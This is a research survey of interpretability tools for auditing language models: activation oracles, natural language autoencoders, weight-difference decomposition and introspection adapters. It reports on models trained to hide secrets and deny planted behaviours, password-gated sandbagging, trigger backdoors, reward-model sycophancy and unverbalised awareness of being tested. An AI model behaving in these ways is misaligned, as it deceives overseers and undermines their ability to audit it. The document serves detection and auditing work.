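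$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it is added to, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, or the difference between two models' activations, without further adjustment.

The training data has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target has a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that prompt. The second consists of yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. Examples of this kind can be made from any unlabelled text. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

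None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model. Even so, the oracles could read some of what fine-tuning had added. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on the secret-keeping models from the work on output control, using prompts that demand the secret directly. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instruction it scored 59% against 52%, but prefilling had already reached about 96% there. (The researchers wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the one that did better on validation prompts, which helps the oracle a little.)

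They also gave the oracle the difference between a tuned model's activations and its base model's, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent that read the answers scored about 2 out of 5 on models trained on harmful advice, meaning it could name the subject of the training. The Activation Difference Lens scored about the same, but needed its steering strength tuned for each model.

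### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need any answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the target, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it, called the explanation. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, reads only the explanation and computes a vector $\hat h$. The pair does well if $\hat h$ is close to $h$:

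$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

Researchers report this as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

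Training goes as follows:

1. *Warm start.* The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short summary of each text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbaliser writes several explanations for each new activation.
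3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. The closer this is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring explanations more likely.
4. In the same step, ordinary regression makes the reconstructor better at recovering activations from these explanations.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even true. Without the warm start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went up. A penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style also helps keep the text in normal English. The drawback is that this style comes from Claude's summaries. Claude wrote them under instructions to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, so when an explanation is phrased as a thought, that phrasing comes partly from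 the warm start.

The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes the method impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

### Russian answers to English questions

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, the NLA explanations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, starting before the word "vodka", the prompt's only possible clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they checked, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the answer began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

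This suggested that the model had learned to look for the user's "real" language. The researchers suspected training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the data exists independently of the NLA. It also shows an advantage over an oracle. An investigator would hardly have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian, and a yes to that question could have been a guess. (Published case studies are successes, of course, and don't show how many suggestions led nowhere.)

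In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside the model contributes to an output, supported this account.

### Suspicions the model doesn't state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to measure evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 never puts into words. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a grader counted the transcript as aware if the NLA's explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary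 for general readers, gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The absolute numbers mean little. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$). It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model stated its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of an answer several thousand tokens long.

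The comparisons between conditions are better evidence. The measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards "test", fell when they steered it away, and stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a model would give the same results if it represented only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark. The experiments show that the NLA picks up something that differs between tests and real use, but not that this is a belief about being tested.

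### Auditing the reward-model sycophant

The hardest test was an audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 version of the reward-model sycophant. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, which meant showing that the model encodes the fact that it is exploiting documented biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on general text, without any of the documents about these biases used to train the model.

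Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the sycophantic model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the NLA, such agents succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents connect the model's individual habits to a common cause, but it didn't help them find many more habits. Agents that could search the training documents did well without an NLA.

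Two choices made this easier than an ordinary audit. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would probably have missed the root cause. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the sycophant, so its weights already contained what the sycophant had learned. A developer auditing its own model can do the same, but the result is harder to interpret because the verbaliser might have got its description of the reward-model biases from its own weights rather than from the activation.

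### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements, or confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the original text. Claims about the theme were true most often, followed by claims about names and then alleged quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

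An investigator should read explanations for their themes and trust a detail only if it recurs. But these rules are based on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. They may not apply to claims about what the model believes or intends, because there is no text to check those against.

With more training, the FVE rose but the share of false claims stayed about the same. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims.

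Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. Using a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, he changed one claim at a time in its explanations to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. Still, paraphrasing an explanation left the score intact and masking its content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend on the gist of an explanation and hardly on its details.

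Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In every standard run, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false words that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, since shuffling the explanations, paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE. But a good paraphrase preserves false claims, so their test might not detect this kind of code.

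### Reading the activation or answering from elsewhere

Even a true description may not have come from the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines "privileged" information as what can be learned only from a model's internal states. Instead of using such information, a verbaliser can work out the input text from the activations and answer from that, or it can use its own knowledge.

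Li and colleagues first examined a benchmark from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country has. A Llama 3.1 8B verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations got 64% right on average. The ordinary model, given the input text and no activations, also got 64%. They then trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the verbaliser's on most tasks. Success on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of privileged information.

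Next they taught the target model facts about invented people, which the verbaliser couldn't know:

- When the facts fitted the people's names, as when a person's country matched the origin of their name, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time.
- When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%.
- When the countries, foods and games were themselves invented, the verbaliser got nothing right.

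The last experiment reversed the roles by training the verbaliser, but not the target, on the facts. The verbaliser now gave many correct answers, and was correct on 45% of the favourite-food questions, which had at most ten possible answers. These correct answers came from the verbaliser's own training. An auditor using such a tool could therefore attribute a secret to a model that had never learned it.

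This is strong evidence against the verbalisers that Li and colleagues tested, which were Patchscopes and a model trained on one question-answering dataset. Activation oracles have broader training and do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of the test, and their oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. These scores are low, but an oracle couldn't get them from stereotypes about names.

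Experiments on the secret-word models give cleaner evidence that oracles can read privileged information, at least when narrow fine-tuning has put it there. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave oracles activations from the user's prompt only, before the target had written any hint. The input text was the same for all 20 secret words, so an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles they tested did better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that fine-tuned secrets are the one area where reading activations can beat reading the transcript. It adds that a verbaliser built from the same base model shares the target's assumptions, and that its own experiments do not separate the effect of those shared assumptions from the effect of reading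 the activations.

For most other uses, it is unclear whether an oracle does better than a model that reads the text instead of the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) briefly trained such a model on the same tasks, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little to monitoring a model whose transcript is available, but could still be useful for finding out what fine-tuning has changed.

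### Editing an explanation to change the answer

Another way to test an explanation is to edit it and steer the model with the change. If the explanation describes something the model uses, this should change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two vectors.

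With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several tokens or layers, or the reconstructor may have recovered it imperfectly.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit didn't name any number that the model could have copied. (The original behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it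 through Anthropic's public interface.)

These results show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a vector that affects the model in the intended way. It's less clear whether they show that the original explanation was accurate. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the model may respond to the vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, regardless of what the vector represented before the edit. A stricter test would compare edits to true claims with edits to confabulated ones. If both steered the model equally well, successful steering would not be evidence that an explanation was accurate.

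### Vague, wrong or overconfident oracles

Oracles have their own reliability problems. Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for common faults such as invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. One test gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answer changes. An oracle that only recognises the tokens would fail this test, but one that infers the surrounding text could still pass.

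Their improved oracle raised the overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest gain came from better training questions. To write each question, a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part in a way that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The new oracle still often made things up. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for specific tasks could match a linear probe but never clearly beat one, so an investigator who already has a precise question and labelled examples may be better off with a probe.

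An oracle rarely answers "I don't know." Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of estimating its confidence, using 6,000 secret-word samples for each method and oracle. AUROC measures how well the confidence estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
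| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer as written | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

An oracle's stated confidence is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Scoring a fixed list of candidate answers works best, partly because it removes generic answers like "secret" and "password", which made up most of the errors in free text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a similar format to ask an oracle whether the target believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It compares the logits of the two words and asks the question with the options in both orders, so that their order doesn't decide the answer.

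An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so agreement between samples is the practical way to judge which answers to trust. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, 46.6% of an oracle's answers were right. Accuracy was 94.3% when at least eight of ten samples agreed, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

### Which model to train the reader on

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspect model, to get it used to that model's activations, can make the oracle less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words while giving hints about it, and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3 named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and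 those trained on a model hiding the same word only 35%.

The blind spot was specific to the word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" could still read "moon", and vice versa. A probe could find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was left out of its answer. Removing the oracle's training from a few middle layers partly restored the word. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words. Until this is tested more widely, it is safer to use an oracle trained on the base model, or at least to compare the two.

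NLAs trained on the original model can often be reused on fine-tuned versions of it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied published NLAs to fine-tuned versions of four models. After light fine-tuning, the NLAs usually reconstructed activations about as well as before, although they did clearly worse on Llama 3.3 70B. Reconstruction failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. An outside auditor therefore can't assume that an NLA for an early checkpoint will work on the finished model.

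They also gave the NLAs the difference between the tuned and original models' activations. This revealed the secret word for most of the models hiding one. It worked best at tokens before the user's message, and the tuned model didn't need to write anything. A control was essential because the NLA's output included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model, whatever its secret word. Testing only the model hiding "book" would have made the method look more effective than it was.

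The NLA did less well on three emergently misaligned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. An agent that read the NLA's explanations of the activation differences averaged 2.67 out of 5 for describing the training. It averaged 3.18 using an activation oracle and 3.55 using the Activation Difference Lens. An agent that could only ask the models up to five questions scored 1.80. The NLA's explanations tended to open with the genre of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the financial advice only in passing, so the agent mistook the genre for the main finding.

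Activation differences are unlike the inputs an NLA is normally trained on, which may explain part of the gap. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning on differences from six secret-word models, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven models with other secret words, the Qwen NLA then named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, and still rarely named the wrong ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still never named the words it had always missed before.

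## Reading weight changes and training models to report them

A method that reads activations can miss a behaviour that none of the chosen texts bring out. Comparing weights requires no texts, and subtracting the original model's weights from the post-trained model's gives everything that training changed, including a response to a trigger phrase that nobody has thought of. For a model with 8 billion parameters, however, the result is 8 billion numbers. Researchers have tried to make sense of them by using linear algebra to find the main directions of the change and by training models to describe their own changes in words.

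### The main directions of a weight change

Most of a model's weights are in matrices that multiply activations. If training changes a matrix by $\Delta W = W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}}$, its output for an activation $a$ changes by $\Delta W a$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the change as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

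Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_i$ is present in the input, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output, multiplied by a strength $\sigma_i$. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could need 4,096 pieces, but fine-tuning usually produces far fewer that matter. This is partly by construction. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ can't contain more than $r$ pieces, and Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench models with rank 64. But the changes are more concentrated than that. A measure called the stable rank,

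$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

is 1 if a single piece does all the work and 64 if 64 pieces are equally strong. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* found values mostly between 1 and 2 in the matrices of an AuditBench adapter. Narrow training data may explain this, since similar examples should push the weights in similar directions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, produces a different pattern of strengths, so results from LoRA models may not carry over to it.

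Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest pieces of the weight change to detect unusual inputs. They take the top 20 output directions from two matrices in each layer, run the tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the range of similarities between the activations and each direction. They then flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside that range. They tested this on nine kinds of backdoored model, which drop their safety rules when a trigger appears. For eight of the nine, the method flagged 93% to 100% of completions with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged only 67% of completions with the trigger, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations, so the recorded range would already have included the trigger's effect.

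Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three released chat models. They ran a million transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten transcripts at either extreme of every direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of it concerns Midjourney.

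The absence of a direction is harder to interpret. Political content makes up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's training data, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. Their audit can also find only behaviours that occur in the million transcripts, so it loses much of the advantage of starting from the weights.

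Weight directions are also poor at showing whether a fine-tune is harmful. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), the *Watch the Weights* decomposition separated harmful fine-tunes from benign ones with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66. It is unclear whether activations do better in general. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the published results for *Watch the Weights* and the Activation Difference Lens aren't comparable, because the first are detection rates for individual inputs and the second are grades for a description of a whole model.

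### Keeping only the strongest piece

SVD rank truncation throws away all but the strongest piece of each weight change:

$$W^{\text{truncated}} = W^{\text{base}} + \sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The auditor then talks to the resulting model. The AuditBench models had two kinds of training, one that planted a behaviour and one that taught the model to deny it. The method relies on the hypothesis that the strongest piece holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the denial. If so, the truncated model should still have the behaviour and be more likely to admit it.

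In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts asking for a confession, and a GPT-5 investigator made ten guesses from the answers. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With its full adapter, the only fault it reported was hedging too much. The truncated version reported that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain affiliations or credentials, which is close to the truth.

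The method worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on transcripts, probably in part because truncation can at best undo the training to deny. Before that training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time, but the transcript-trained models only 10.5%. The transcript-trained models' weight changes were also spread over more pieces.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* concludes that the behavioural changes are geometrically concentrated. That may be true even if the strongest component doesn't hold the behaviour and the others don't hold the denial, a split that the earlier post calls speculative. Truncation also makes the whole change smaller, and weakening the effects of both kinds of training might itself reduce the denial. Scaling down the full adapter by the same amount would be a useful control.

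Choosing how many pieces to keep is another problem. The reward-model sycophant has 52 biases, and the investigator identified none of them from the strongest piece alone. It identified three biases with either two or three pieces, but started to suspect that reward models were involved only with three pieces. The sycophant's stable ranks are much higher than those in AuditBench, so an auditor could use the stable rank as a rough guide to how many pieces to keep.

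A few researchers have had language models read weights directly, without decomposing them first. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to read the weights of small transformers and work out what they compute, with 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen. An earlier version had stuck at 45% because it relied on a shortcut in its input and never processed the weight matrices. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked language models to pick out a poisoned model by reading its weights as plain text, without running code. On the easiest version, in which the model was poisoned during its original training, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 23 times out of 28. A model poisoned afterwards differs from the clean one only by small changes spread across all its weights, which is much closer to what an auditor of post-training would have to find.

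### Training a model to describe its own change

A fine-tuned model already turns its weight change into behaviour every time it runs. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, therefore use the model itself as the reader. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies $M_1, \dots, M_n$ of a base model, each on different, known content.
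2. Attach one new LoRA adapter $A$ to all the copies and train it so that each copy answers a question $q_i$ about its training with the correct description $y_i$. Only the adapter's weights change.
3. Attach the adapter to a model whose training is unknown, and ask it the question.

The training loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

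where $M_i \oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter attached. In these experiments every copy got the same question and the same adapter, so whatever made one answer differ from another had to come from the copy's own weights.

For their first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 models, each with a hidden topic that it brings up only after a secret code. One model mentioned the NBA in its answers when the user's message began with the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. On Qwen3 4B, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for naming the hidden topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. A language model that guessed the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter didn't need the code, and it worked nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character that hadn't appeared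 in its training.

In the second experiment, on knowledge, Goel and colleagues trained each model on 100 invented news stories, all expanded from one headline that never appeared in the stories. With an adapter trained on thousands of such models, new models could output their headlines quite accurately.

But neither adapter could do the other's job. These are the average scores for Qwen3 4B:

| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
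|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would not know which adapter to use. Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training sets.

They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder because the model would have to run its own code-detector backwards, which may be like recovering a password from a scrambled version of it, whereas naming the topic only requires activating some version of the behaviour. An auditor could learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball without learning what triggers it. Google DeepMind's auditing agent had the same difficulty with conditional quirks.

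### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, set out to make this approach generalise. They used a larger base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and built eight categories of models to train on:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
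| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, sometimes with harmless habits as distractions |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

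The first stage of training uses the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning. The second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues hold back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, have the adapter report on models with those behaviours, and have a judge score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then apply DPO to pairs of reports in which the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least two points lower. Some pairs instead contrast the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. The adapter therefore learns from plausible wrong answers as well as right ones. Adding this stage raised the rate of correct reports, particularly on AuditBench, where an auditing agent did better with the adapter than with any earlier tool.

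The adapter's results on the reward-model sycophant show what kind of learning it can detect. Over 100 general questions, the model with the adapter admitted to 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had picked up without direct training. But it never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, so an aim behind dozens of behaviours was well outside its experience. Natural language autoencoders, which were better at exposing the common cause than the separate habits, had nearly the opposite strengths, so an auditor would probably want both. (The 16 counts only correct admissions, and doesn't show how many false ones came with them.)

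The adapter also detected an attack that is hard to see in the training data. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behave normally. A language model condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses, and in 57.8% of runs these guesses included a loss of refusals. The reports never mentioned a cipher. The cipher names appeared only in the user's messages, which the models were not trained to write.

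The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is weaker. With the adapter attached, two models that AISI had trained to sandbag claimed some form of it in 33.0% of responses. The false-positive rate on AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, was 15.8%. A single claim therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbagged, one claim would raise the probability from 10% to about 19%. Further claims from the same model would add less evidence than the first, because whatever causes one false claim is likely to cause the same error each time the model is asked.

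The details of the claims were also wrong. A typical claim was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly without a password, which comes directly from the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the AISI models may share some other feature with that training set, and they had no harmless fine-tunes of Llama 70B as controls. Still, ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably.

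### Scale, variety and false reports

Larger models benefit more from an adapter. On new models from the training categories, the rate of correct reports with an adapter rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3 14B. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

More variety in the training models also helps, but mostly with behaviours similar to those in training. Going from one category to seven raised the rate on Qwen3 14B from 20.5% to 64.4% for new models of familiar kinds. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. The number of models in each category matters less. An adapter for Llama trained on only 40% of the training models kept all of its performance on AuditBench.

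The adapter's biggest weakness is that it makes false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without any of the trained behaviours, including the original Llama, it often reported behaviours from its training set. Adding the benign roleplay category to the training data also lowered the rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, possibly because it made the adapter more likely to report harmless behaviours.

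An auditor could attach the same adapter to the base model and discard anything reported for both models. This would remove many false reports, but also some true ones. In a separate experiment, adapters made two models report behaviours that predated the adapter's training in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added afterwards. The auditor could also ask about one behaviour at a time. An adapter also trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a given behaviour, so it could screen a list of candidates before the auditor tests them on the model's actual answers.

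### Side effects that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers planted a behaviour and then asked the model to report it. A developer is more likely to worry about side effects, such as a customer-service model that has become worse at refusing harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published for their own purposes. The researchers measured how far each model's compliance with harmful requests had moved from the base model's, using 1,523 prompts in 13 categories such as fraud and malware. They then trained adapters to report the change in a given category.

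They also designed a new adapter for this task, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter. An ordinary introspection adapter works from the input $x$ to each layer. The new one receives two separate inputs: the output of the layer's original weights, $h_{\text{base}} = W_0x$, and the amount that fine-tuning adds to it, $\Delta h$. It combines them as

$$h = h_{\text{base}} + B\,\big[A_{\text{base}}\,\text{norm}(h_{\text{base}})\,;\;A_{\Delta}\,\text{norm}(\Delta h)\big]$$

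where $A_{\text{base}}$, $A_\Delta$ and $B$ are learned matrices and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. This requires the fine-tuning to be available as a separate addition, as it is with LoRA.

In the hardest test, both the fine-tuned models and the categories of harm were new to the adapter. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct about whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

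| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model, no adapter | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The delta-aware adapter did best, but on Gemma it was hardly better than giving the same answer every time. On a score that weights the three possible answers equally, the adapter beat the constant answer by 43.5 to 21.7 on Qwen, but only by 26.3 to 22.5 on Gemma. This score is fairer to the adapter because a constant answer can be right about only one of the three. The adapter did better on familiar categories, with an accuracy of 72.6% on new Qwen models against 64.6% for the constant answer. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a paragraph about what changed, and these paragraphs were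 consistently better than what the models wrote without an adapter. For now, such reports could help a developer decide which fine-tunes to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

### Whether the reports are introspection

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter brings out an ability that the models already have. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even adding one fixed vector to the activations at layer 20 made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A fixed vector can't contain information about a particular model's behaviour, so the content of the reports must already be easy for the model to put into words. Shenoy and colleagues do not call this introspection in the strict sense.

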